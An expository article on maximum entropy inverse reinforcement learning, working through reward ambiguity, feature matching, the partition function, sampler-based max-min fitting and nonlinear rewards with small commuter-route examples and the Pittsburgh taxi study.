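# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning: matching trajectory distributions, the partition function, and nonlinear rewards

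## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover, and why demonstrations do not settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Maximum entropy IRL is a family of IRL methods in which a course of action becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model the routes of taxi drivers. By 2022 a later version was the most popular formulation of IRL, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

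Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because people often find a task easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could write down the weights on these factors. A reward also tends to transfer better to new settings than a learned rule of behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a small change in the environment can make such a rule useless while the reward behind it still applies.

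### A commute as a decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. For someone driving to work, the states are junctions and the actions are the roads leading out of them. The transitions are nearly certain, with rare exceptions such as a closed level crossing. The reward might be minus the minutes each road takes. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the driver got there.

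A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions that results, here one morning's drive, and its probability under a policy is a product of the driver's choices and the road network's responses:

p(τ) = P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The return r(τ) is the sum of the step rewards along the trajectory. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, but this is unnecessary for a trip with a definite end. Others use costs, which are negative rewards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

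In IRL the reward is missing from this list. Instead, the learner has a set of demonstrated trajectories and, in the classical version, full knowledge of the transition probabilities. The learner must find a reward that explains the demonstrations.

### Too many rewards fit

Suppose the commuter has three routes, and that two features describe each of them.

| Route | Miles of motorway | Turns |
|---|---|---|
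| Motorway | 8 | 2 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |
| Back streets | 0 | 6 |

The commuter takes the motorway route every day. They may like motorways, since a reward of 1 per motorway mile and 0 per turn gives the routes totals of 8, 4 and 0. They may equally well dislike turns, since −1 per turn alone gives −2, −4 and −6. They may even dislike motorways a little and turns a lot. With −1 per motorway mile and −3 per turn, the totals are −14, −16 and −18, so the motorway route still scores highest. The data therefore don't determine even the sign of the motorway weight.

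The most trivial explanation is a reward of zero everywhere. Every route then earns the same total reward, so every policy is optimal and no demonstration could rule out this reward.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified this degeneracy as a key issue. It arises even when the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy, so more demonstrations would not remove it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present Ng and Russell's condition for a policy to be optimal as a set of linear inequalities on the reward, one for each possible deviation. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. So does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies them, and so does the sum of two such rewards, so the candidate rewards form a cone.

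Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer separate differences between reward functions that never change the optimal policy, such as scale or potential shaping (extra terms that don't change the ranking of policies), from differences that do, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. The ambiguity in the commuter's case is harmful. A commuter who dislikes turns and one who likes motorways look identical on the current roads, but if the city opens a new road with no motorway and a single turn, the first will switch to it and the second will keep to the old route.

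### Matching features instead

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate well without determining which reward is true. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of a state's features and w is the vector of their unknown weights. A policy's expected return is then w · μ(π), so it depends on the policy only through μ(π), the vector of feature expectations. These are the expected totals of each feature along a trajectory, which for the commuter are the average motorway miles and average number of turns per trip.

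Now let a learner find a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. If the weight vector has length at most 1, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The learner's return is within ε of the demonstrator's under every weight vector of that length, including the true one, whichever that is. Exact matching is also necessary for such a guarantee, because if the two policies differed in some feature, a reward that depended only on that feature would give them different returns.

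Their algorithm alternates two steps. It first finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights separate the demonstrator from the collection by more than ε. At that point, choosing one of the collected policies at random at the start of each trajectory, with suitable probabilities, gives feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. The sufficient number of demonstrations grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. In a 128 by 128 grid world with 64 features, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than a learner that copied the expert's action in each state it had seen.

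The guarantee covers only performance, as Abbeel and Ng say, and their driving experiment shows that an algorithm can imitate a driver well without recovering the driver's reward. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm produced a recognisable imitation of every one. The learned weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a negative weight for the "nice" driver and a large positive one for the driver who tried to hit other cars. For a third driver, who kept to the middle lane and ignored all traffic, the algorithm put a weight of 0.81 on the middle lane and a slightly positive weight, 0.009, on collisions. Taken literally, the second weight means that this driver slightly preferred to collide. The weight is small and the imitation was good, but it should not be taken as a finding about the driver's preferences.

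Matching leaves the policy undetermined too. Suppose the commuter's trips average 4 motorway miles and 4 turns. Taking the mixed route every day produces those averages, and so does tossing a coin each morning to choose between the motorway and the back streets. The two habits earn the same return under every linear reward, but they have no route in common, so they lead to different predictions of tomorrow's drive. The reward is also undetermined. Weights of −1 per mile and −2 per turn make all three routes tie at −12, and weights of 1 and 2 make them tie at 12. Both habits are optimal under either set of weights, even though the first set penalises miles and turns and the second rewards them. Ziebart and colleagues started from these two ambiguities and noted that earlier work had no method for resolving them.

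### Choosing by the widest margin

Because many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, Ng and Russell suggested picking the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which at least rules out a reward of zero everywhere. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) turned this idea into a practical method for robot navigation. It finds the smallest reward weights under which each demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin, with a larger margin for alternatives that stray further from the demonstration. From a single example path, the planner learned to follow roads or stay under trees, depending on the example, on an unseen part of the map.

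No reward can satisfy the margin constraints when the demonstrator is inconsistent. If a commuter takes the motorway on some days and the back streets on others, each route has to beat the other by a margin. Ratliff and colleagues allowed for such violations by adding slack variables, which measure how far each demonstration falls short, and penalising them. A small calculation shows that, with only these two routes and an even split between them, their objective is lowest when all the weights are zero, which is the degenerate reward again. With an uneven split, a linear penalty on slack and only a light one on large weights, the more frequent route wins by the full margin and the remaining days count as errors. The fitted weights are then the same whether the commuter takes the motorway on 60 per cent of days or on 95.

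Ziebart and colleagues objected more generally that the method suffers when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and much better than the alternatives. They expected this to happen often, because people behave imperfectly and care about things that a planner's model leaves out. Ratliff and colleagues wanted a planner that reproduces good paths, and they were agnostic about whether a true reward existed. A reward that clearly favors one path is enough for that purpose, but predicting how often the commuter will take the back streets requires a model that assigns probabilities to trajectories.

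### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory do most of the work from here on. The entropy of a distribution p measures how uncertain its outcome is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

If a commuter picks between two routes by flipping a fair coin, the entropy of the choice is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The entropy falls to 0.50 if the commuter takes one route 80% of the time, and to zero if the commuter always takes the same route.

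Entropy can also be interpreted in terms of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities q and receives a penalty of −log q(x), called the log loss, when x occurs. The penalty is small if the forecaster thought x likely and infinite if the forecaster ruled it out. Forecasting the true distribution p minimizes the expected penalty, and that minimum is H(p).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra penalty for forecasting with q when the truth is p:

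KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the true split is 80 to 20 and the forecaster announces 50 to 50, the expected penalty is 0.69 and the lowest possible is 0.50, so the divergence is 0.19. Swapping the two distributions changes the result. If the commuter actually chooses by tossing a fair coin and the forecaster announces 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.22.

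### The principle of maximum entropy

Edwin Jaynes proposed that when the evidence allows many distributions, we should choose the one with the highest entropy. *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) justifies this choice as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". A distribution with lower entropy would lean towards some outcomes for no stated reason. Holmes explains in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that someone who knows nothing should give every outcome equal probability, and someone who knows a little should use all of that information and nothing beyond it.

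The commuter's averages of 4 miles and 4 turns require the motorway and the back streets to have equal probability, but leave the probability of the mixed route free. Always taking the mixed route has zero entropy, and a coin toss between the other two has entropy 0.69. The maximum entropy rule gives each route a probability of one third, where the entropy is log 3, about 1.10.

Maximum entropy has a second justification, for those who don't find "noncommittal" a sufficient reason. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) presents it as a game and traces the result back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979. A forecaster announces a distribution q, then an opponent picks the true distribution from all those that match the known averages. The forecaster incurs the expected log loss. To minimize the worst-case loss, the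 forecaster should announce the maximum entropy distribution.

A forecaster who assigns probability one third to each of the commuter's routes has a loss of 1.10 whatever the opponent does. Suppose the forecaster instead favours the mixed route, for example by assigning it one half and each of the others one quarter. The loss then falls to 0.69 if the commuter always takes the mixed route but rises to 1.39 if the commuter never does, and the opponent will choose the second case.

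In the general proof, the known facts are averages. Under mild conditions, the maximum entropy distribution p* is then the exponential of a weighted sum of the averaged quantities, divided by a normalising constant. Its log loss is therefore linear in those quantities, so its expected loss is H(p*) under every distribution with the right averages, and the opponent's choice among them makes no difference. The opponent can choose p* itself, and any other forecast then has an expected loss greater than H(p*).

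The strength of this argument depends on whether it is sensible to guard against the worst case, and Grünwald and Dawid don't take sides. They note that minimax reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. Jaynes (1968) also says in *Prior Probabilities* that the method gives reliable predictions only for quantities on which the resulting distribution is sharply peaked. Assigning one third to each of three routes fairly summarizes two averages, but the distribution is too flat to reliably predict which route someone will take tomorrow morning.

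Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to whole trajectories. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature expectations match, and chose the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that meets it. The weights in that distribution's exponential become the weights of a reward. This determines the behaviour, but several rewards can still produce it. In the commuter's case, weights of −1 and −2, 1 and 2, or zero and zero all give the three routes equal totals, and so a probability of one third each. Every two miles of motorway in the table replace exactly one turn, so no set of trips on these three routes could separate the value of a mile from that of a turn.

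## Three routes worked by hand: from KL divergence to a max-min problem

A smaller example with a single feature, travel time, avoids the ambiguity between miles and turns. Three routes to the same place take 1, 2 and 3 minutes, and over many trips a driver uses them 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. These shares are the demonstrator distribution, p_E. The driver's average travel time is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4 minutes.

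The dynamics are deterministic, so the driver's choice fixes the whole trajectory, and the driver can produce any distribution over the three routes. If chance events such as traffic jams also affected the trajectory, the derivation would need a correction.

### The exponential model

Write φ(τ) for the feature totals along a trajectory τ and μ_E for the demonstrator's expected totals. Ziebart's rule is to choose the distribution p that solves

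maximise H(p) subject to Σ p(τ) φ(τ) = μ_E and Σ p(τ) = 1.

Lagrange multipliers turn a constrained problem like this into an unconstrained one. Give the feature constraint a vector of multipliers w and the normalisation constraint a multiplier λ:

L = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + w · (Σ p(τ) φ(τ) − μ_E) + λ (Σ p(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + w · φ(τ) + λ = 0, so p(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) · exp(λ − 1).

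The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every trajectory and only makes the probabilities add to one. Calling it 1/Z(r), and calling w · φ(τ) the reward r(τ), gives the MaxEnt model:

p_r(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(r), where Z(r) = Σ exp(r(τ)) over all feasible trajectories.

Z(r) is the partition function, and the multipliers that enforce the feature constraints are now the weights of a reward function. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) derives the model in a slightly more general way, by finding the distribution that matches the features while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the environment's transition probabilities. When the dynamics are deterministic and the start is fixed, every feasible trajectory has the same weight under those probabilities, so the problem reduces to maximising entropy.

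Under this model, two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, regardless of where the roads fork. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. One path splits off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. The MaxEnt model gives each path a probability of one third. An alternative model applies the exponential rule at each junction separately, using the best reward still reachable after each action. It gives one half to the path that splits off early and one quarter to each of the others, and these probabilities change for the return trip from B to A.

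The scale of the reward also matters here, as it did not when IRL assumed an optimal demonstrator. Multiplying a reward by ten never changes which route is best, but it changes the probability that the model assigns to that route. With a reward of −θ × time, θ = 0.1 gives the three routes 37, 33 and 30 per cent, and θ = 10 gives the fastest route more than 99.99 per cent. A fitted θ therefore combines how much the driver dislikes a minute of travel with how consistently the driver acts on that dislike. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) and some other formulations divide the reward by an explicit temperature, but choices alone determine only the ratio of reward to temperature.

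### Fitting the reward

To choose θ, compare the model with the driver. The KL divergence between them expands to

KL(p_E || p_r) = Σ p_E(τ) log p_E(τ) − Σ p_E(τ) log p_r(τ) = −H(p_E) − E_E[r] + log Z(r),

where E_E is an average over demonstrations. The entropy H(p_E) doesn't depend on the reward, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

ℓ(r) = E_E[r] − log Z(r),

which is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a demonstration. Minimising KL is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, an equivalence that Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use to learn controllers from the operating records of industrial processes.

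The log-likelihood ℓ increases with E_E[r] and decreases with log Z. Adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory raises both terms by 5, so ℓ stays the same. It improves only when demonstrated trajectories gain reward relative to the alternatives. A reward of zero everywhere, which earlier methods had to exclude by hand, fits poorly under this objective because it gives each route a probability of one third, for a KL divergence of 0.297.

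The gradient of ℓ takes one line. Differentiating log Z gives Σ exp(r(τ)) ∇r(τ) / Z, which is the average of ∇r under the model, so

∇ℓ = E_E[∇r] − E_{p_r}[∇r].

For a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector, so the gradient is the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the model's. For the three routes, the feature is negative travel time, so the gradient is the model's average travel time minus the demonstrator's 1.4 minutes. If the model's average is above 1.4 minutes, θ should rise.

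| θ | Route probabilities | Model's average time | Gradient | ℓ | KL from driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.000 | 0.600 | −1.099 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.425 | 0.025 | −0.808 | 0.006 |
| 1.06 | 0.682, 0.236, 0.082 | 1.400 | 0.000 | −0.807 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1.149 | −0.251 | −0.943 | 0.141 |

The optimum has a closed form here. With x = exp(−θ), the model's average time is (1 + 2x + 3x²) / (1 + x + x²). Setting this equal to 1.4 gives x ≈ 0.3465 and θ ≈ 1.06.

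At the optimum, the model matches the driver's average time exactly but not the route probabilities, because one parameter can't reproduce two independent shares. The model's entropy is 0.807 and the driver's is 0.802. The difference, 0.005, is the remaining KL divergence. How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Over 1,000 trips, the driver's record is about 150 times less probable under the model than under the true shares, which is good evidence that the driver's choices depend on more than a constant dislike of each minute. Over ten trips, the factor is only 1.05.

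Giving each route its own free reward removes the discrepancy. Rewards of log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1 (−0.357, −1.609 and −2.303) make Z equal to 1 and the KL divergence equal to zero. The second minute now lowers the reward by 1.25 and the third by 0.69. This perfect fit is not very informative, because setting the rewards to the logarithms of the driver's own probabilities would fit any driver who uses all three routes. It also gives no prediction for a new four-minute route, whereas the one-parameter model predicts, perhaps wrongly, that the route would get 2.8 per cent of trips.

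When the reward is linear, ℓ is concave in the weights, because its second derivative is minus the variance of the features under the model, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local optimum. (Ziebart and colleagues call the function convex, the usual term when one minimises its negative.) But there may be no finite optimum. For a driver who always takes the fastest route, a larger θ is always slightly better, since the model's average time approaches one minute without reaching it. Ziebart and colleagues point to a remedy that Dudík and Schapire worked out for maximum entropy problems in general, which is to require the model to match the averages only to within their sampling error. The problem then becomes maximising the same likelihood minus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which keeps θ finite.

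### Why the partition function is hard

Z has three terms for three routes, but about 10¹⁵ for a trip with two choices at each of 50 junctions. Arora and Doshi note that the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, the sum becomes an integral over all possible motions. The gradient is no easier to compute, because E_{p_r}[∇r] averages over the same trajectories and changes with every update of the reward.

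Ziebart and colleagues warn that the sum can also be infinite when trips can be arbitrarily long, even if every step has a negative reward. Suppose the number of routes doubles with each extra minute. If θ is 1.06, each route's weight shrinks by a factor of 2.9 per minute, faster than the number of routes grows, so Z is finite. If θ is below log 2, about 0.69, the weights shrink more slowly than the number of routes grows, and the sum diverges. Ziebart and colleagues add that the best-fitting weights always give a finite Z as long as the demonstrations end after finitely many steps.

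An ordinary reinforcement learner can ignore Z because the reward is fixed and Z doesn't depend on the policy. IRL compares different rewards, so it needs Z. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, give an example with two tasks, one of which gives every trajectory a higher reward. If a learner assigns each of two trajectories to the task that gives it more reward, both go to the higher-reward task. After the learner subtracts log Z from each task's rewards, each trajectory goes to the task it fits better.

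In small discrete problems with known dynamics, dynamic programming computes Z exactly without listing every trajectory. In other problems, the learner has to approximate Z, and many methods for doing so start from the same identity.

### Replacing log Z with an optimisation

Take any distribution q over trajectories and write out its divergence from the model:

KL(q || p_r) = E_q[log q] − E_q[log p_r] = −H(q) − E_q[r] + log Z(r).

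Rearranging gives

log Z(r) = E_q[r] + H(q) + KL(q || p_r).

KL divergence is never negative, so E_q[r] + H(q) is a lower bound on log Z for every q. The bound is exact only when q equals p_r. Hence

log Z(r) = max over q of { E_q[r] + H(q) },

and the gap for any other q is KL(q || p_r). Geng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounds all around*, state the gap in this form for energy-based models, the wider family of models in which probability is proportional to the exponential of a negative "energy". MaxEnt IRL is the member of this family in which the energy is minus the total reward of a trajectory.

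A second proof shows where the gap comes from. Z is the average under q of the importance weight exp(r(τ)) / q(τ), which is also used to estimate Z from samples. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log Z is at least the average log weight, which is E_q[r] + H(q). If q equals p_r, every trajectory has weight Z and the two sides are equal. The bound gets looser as the weights vary more.

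For the three routes at θ = 1.06, log Z is −0.677. Four choices of q give these bounds:

| q | E_q[r] | H(q) | Bound on log Z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, p_r | −1.484 | 0.807 | −0.677 | 0 |
| Best q that never takes route 3 | −1.333 | 0.570 | −0.762 | 0.085 |
| Uniform | −2.120 | 1.099 | −1.021 | 0.344 |
| Always route 1 | −1.060 | 0 | −1.060 | 0.383 |

The best q is a compromise between reward and entropy. Always taking the fastest route earns the most reward but has no entropy, while the uniform distribution has the most entropy but earns less because it takes slow routes as often as fast ones. Log Z is the expected return of the best q plus its entropy, not the expected return alone, which is −1.484. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in a more general setting, where a penalty for departing from a reference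 policy replaces the entropy.

Finding the q that maximises reward plus entropy is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) works through the algebra for language models, where a trajectory is a response to a prompt. Maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the exponential distribution, minus log Z. Since log Z is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect which policy is best. A learner who can't compute Z can therefore train a policy and use it as q, the sampler.

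### The max-min problem

Substituting the identity into ℓ(r) gives

max over r, min over q of { E_E[r] − E_q[r] − H(q) }.

Here the learner looks for a reward that separates the demonstrations from the sampler's trajectories, and trains the sampler to earn that reward while staying as random as possible. Samples can estimate both expected rewards, one from the demonstrations and the other from trajectories that the sampler generates. The entropy needs more than samples, since it depends on the probability that q gives to each trajectory. In the gradient with respect to the reward, the sampler takes the place of the model:

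E_E[∇r] − E_q[∇r],

which is correct when q = p_r.

Yoon and colleagues write the same objective as a difference of two divergences. With the sign reversed and the constant H(p_E) put back, it becomes

min over r, max over q of { KL(p_E || p_r) − KL(q || p_r) }.

Both divergences contain log Z, and it cancels in the subtraction.

The order of the two optimisations matters in practice. If q stays fixed, the objective is linear in the reward and usually has no maximum. With a uniform q, for example, it equals 0.6θ − 1.099 for the three routes and grows without bound as θ rises. An algorithm therefore has to change the reward a little and then update the sampler, rather than optimise the reward fully against the current sampler. The procedure that Gleave and Toyer describe solves for the best policy exactly before each gradient step on the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained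 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) updates policy and reward together in one loop, which takes less computation per step, and caps the length of the weight vector.

For linear rewards the learner may also swap the order, and doing so leads back to the original entropy problem. The swapped problem is

min over q, max over w of { w · (μ_E − μ_q) − H(q) },

where μ_q stands for the sampler's feature expectations. If any feature differs between demonstrator and sampler, some choice of w makes the expression as large as one likes. The minimising q must therefore match every feature. All that remains is −H(q), so among the distributions that match, the best is the one with the highest entropy. The swap is legitimate because the expression is linear in w and convex in q. For the three routes, both orders give −0.807. That is the highest attainable average log-probability of a demonstration,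 and also minus the highest entropy attainable with an average time of 1.4 minutes.

### Forward and reverse KL

Fitting the reward and training the sampler minimise KL divergences in opposite directions. Fitting the reward minimises the forward divergence, KL(p_E || p_r), which averages over the demonstrator's trajectories and so heavily penalises a model that misses any of them. A model that gave route 3 zero probability would have an infinite forward KL, because the driver takes that route on 10 per cent of trips.

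The sampler minimises KL(q || p_r), the reverse divergence, which averages over the routes the sampler takes. It penalises trips on routes to which the model gives low probability, but only mildly penalises leaving a route out. The best sampler that never takes route 3 has a divergence of only 0.085, as the table above shows.

The direction of the divergence doesn't matter if q can represent p_r exactly, since both divergences then reach zero at the same distribution. When q is less flexible than the reward, the two directions lead to different behaviour, as Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. A limited model fitted by forward KL spreads its probability across everything in the data, and may put much of it on poor compromises between distinct behaviours. A limited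 sampler fitted by reverse KL concentrates on some of the good behaviours and omits others. Finn and colleagues consider reverse KL preferable in many applications, because plausible behaviour with less variety is more useful for a robot than varied behaviour that is often bad. However, the policy may never do some of the things the demonstrator did.

### When the sampler is imperfect

An imperfect sampler underestimates log Z, and because the objective subtracts log Z, it overestimates the likelihood. At θ = 1.06 the true average log-probability of a demonstration is −0.807, but a uniform q gives an estimate of −0.463. No reward could achieve that, because the average cannot exceed −H(p_E), which is −0.802. Once θ passes 1.83 the estimate is positive, which would require probabilities above 1.

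A sampler that never takes route 3 causes errors that are harder to notice. If the reward still has one parameter and q is the best response on routes 1 and 2, q can still match the average time of 1.4 minutes by taking route 2 on 40 per cent of trips. Training then settles at θ = log 1.5, about 0.41, instead of 1.06, so the fitted reward penalises delay less than half as much as the correct fit does. The objective converges normally to −0.673, although its true value at this θ is −0.909.

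With one free reward per route, the objective has no upper limit under the same sampler. Raising the reward of route 3 by 10 raises E_E[r] by 1, because the driver takes that route a tenth of the time. E_q[r] doesn't change, because the sampler never produces route 3. Starting from the perfect fit, the apparent log-probability rises from −0.696 to 0.304. The true log-probability falls from −0.802 to −7.50, because the model now gives route 3 a probability of 99.96 per cent. As the reward rises further, the objective keeps increasing while the model gets worse.

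This also happens in trained models. In *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an energy-based model on toy data with the plain max-min objective and saw the energy of the training data drift towards minus infinity, which in IRL terms is a reward growing without limit. In a separate test, they fixed the energy at its correct value and trained only the sampler, which still collapsed onto part of the distribution. Its KL from the data stayed clearly above zero, so the bound can be loose even when the reward is correct.

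One response is to limit the reward. Yoon and colleagues add a penalty on squared energies to keep them bounded. Geng and colleagues instead change the objective, still training the sampler on the lower bound for log Z but fitting the energy with an approximate upper bound, which adds a penalty on gradients. A loose upper bound makes the fit look worse than it is, so loosening it does not improve the objective. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) also fits its reward with an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Its proof requires bounded rewards and a sampler with positive density on every allowed trajectory, which excludes a sampler that never takes route 3.

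### Rewards that are not linear

Hand-picked features limit what a linear reward can express. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that in small problems a learner can fit a separate reward for every state, but that many problems of realistic size need a function that generalises across states, such as a neural network. Let ψ be the network's parameters and r_ψ the reward it computes.

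Most of the derivation carries over to nonlinear rewards. The expansion of the KL divergence does not depend on the reward being linear, so minimising the divergence is still maximum likelihood. The gradient is still E_E[∇r_ψ] − E_{p_r}[∇r_ψ], with ∇r_ψ now computed by backpropagation. The identity for log Z holds for each reward, whatever its form, so the max-min problem is still exact with the max and min in their original order.

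When the reward is a multi-layer network, the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters. Suppose the reward is −w₁ × w₂ × time, a two-layer network with one weight per layer. Setting both weights to 1.03 gives the correct θ of 1.06, and so does setting both to −1.03. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero and the log-likelihood is −1.099, lower than the −0.807 at either solution. A concave function can't dip between two maxima. The gradient at the halfway point is also zero, so gradient ascent that starts there makes no progress. The log-likelihood is still concave in the trajectory rewards, and concavity is lost only because of how the weights produce those rewards. Without concavity in the parameters, the argument for swapping max and min no longer applies.

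Nonlinear rewards also lose the justification by feature matching. For a linear reward, a zero gradient means that the model matches the demonstrator on features chosen in advance, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the true reward follows. For a network, a zero gradient means that the two agree on the averages of ∇r_ψ, which depend on the parameters that training reached. There is then no fixed list of constraints from which to derive the exponential model by maximum entropy, so the exponential form becomes an assumption about the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer therefore rely on the likelihood interpretation when they introduce nonlinear rewards. A weaker property still holds, that p_r has the highest entropy among all distributions with the same expected reward, but it holds for every reward function and so can't help to choose one.

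A sufficiently flexible network could bring the KL to zero and match every feature at once. With limited data, though, it would match the sample rather than the driver's true route probabilities. If the driver's record contains seven trips on route 1, two on route 2 and one on route 3, maximum likelihood with a free reward for each route pushes the reward of an unused fourth route towards minus infinity, because none of the ten trips used it. Shared roads prevent this in practice. A network that assigns rewards to road segments can't lower the reward of an unused route without also lowering the reward of any demonstrated route that uses the same segments.

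## Pittsburgh taxi drivers: computing the partition function exactly

Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between segments as actions. The network has too many routes to list, but a route's reward is a sum over its road segments, so exp(r(τ)) is a product with one factor per segment. An algorithm can therefore add up the products for all the ways of finishing a trip from a given junction just once, and reuse the total for every route that reaches that junction.

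### Two passes over the network

The three routes of 1, 2 and 3 minutes could belong to a small road network. One road goes directly from home to work in 1 minute. Another 1-minute road goes from home to junction B, where the driver can take a 1-minute or a 2-minute road to work. At the fitted θ of 1.06, a 1-minute road has weight exp(−1.06) = 0.3465 and a 2-minute road has weight 0.1201.

The backward pass starts at the destination. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of getting from s to the destination. At work nothing remains to be driven, so Z(work) = 1. Everywhere else,

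Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) · Z(s′), summed over the actions a available at s,

where s′ is the place that a leads to. For the small network this gives

Z(B) = 0.3465 + 0.1201 = 0.4666,
Z(home) = 0.3465 × 1 + 0.3465 × 0.4666 = 0.5082.

The logarithm of 0.5082 is −0.677, the same log Z as before. The recursion saves no work with three routes, but for a chain of 50 junctions with two roads each, it needs 100 multiplications, while summing over every route takes about 10¹⁵ terms.

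Real road networks contain loops, so no ordering of the states guarantees that every Z(s′) is computed before Z(s). The algorithm instead sets Z to 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly updates every state. After N rounds, Z(s) sums over every route from s to the destination of at most N moves. Ziebart and colleagues use a large fixed N to approximate trips of unlimited length.

Dividing each term of the sum by the total gives the probability of each action:

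π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) · Z(s′) / Z(s).

At home, the direct road has probability 0.682 and the road to B has 0.318. At B, the short road has probability 0.743 and the long road has 0.257.

The forward pass then starts with probability 1 at home and pushes it along the roads. A share of 0.318 reaches B, where it divides into 0.318 × 0.743 = 0.236 for the short road and 0.082 for the long one. These are the model's probabilities for routes 2 and 3, now obtained without listing any routes. Let D(s, a) be the expected number of times that a trip takes action a at s. The gradient for a linear reward is

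∇ℓ = μ_E − Σ D(s, a) φ(s, a).

In the example, the expected minutes are 0.682 × 1 + 0.318 × 1 + 0.236 × 1 + 0.082 × 2 = 1.40. This equals the driver's average, so the gradient is zero and fitting stops.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same drivers, give a neater version for roads with predictable outcomes. They compute a second sum, Z′(s), over all ways of getting from the start to s, and multiply:

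D(s, a) = Z′(s) · exp(r(s, a)) · Z(s′) / Z(start).

For the short road out of B, this is 0.3465 × 0.3465 × 1 / 0.5082 = 0.236 again. The reward update multiplies each feature's cost by the exponential of a small step along the gradient, which raises the cost of features that appear more in the model's routes than in the drivers' routes. Because the exponential is always positive, a feature that starts as a cost remains a cost.

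### Counting paths and the problem of label bias

Taking logarithms of the recursion, with V(s) = log Z(s), gives

V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)).

An ordinary value function takes the maximum of r(s, a) + V(s′) over the actions. V is a soft value function because it replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The difference matters whenever one action leads to several good paths, because the maximum depends only on the best one.

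The main alternative in the taxi study, the action-based model, values a road by the maximum over its continuations. At the first junction in the earlier example, it therefore gives a road with one good continuation the same weight as a road with two, which is why it split three equally good paths unevenly. The soft value function gives the road with two continuations twice the weight.

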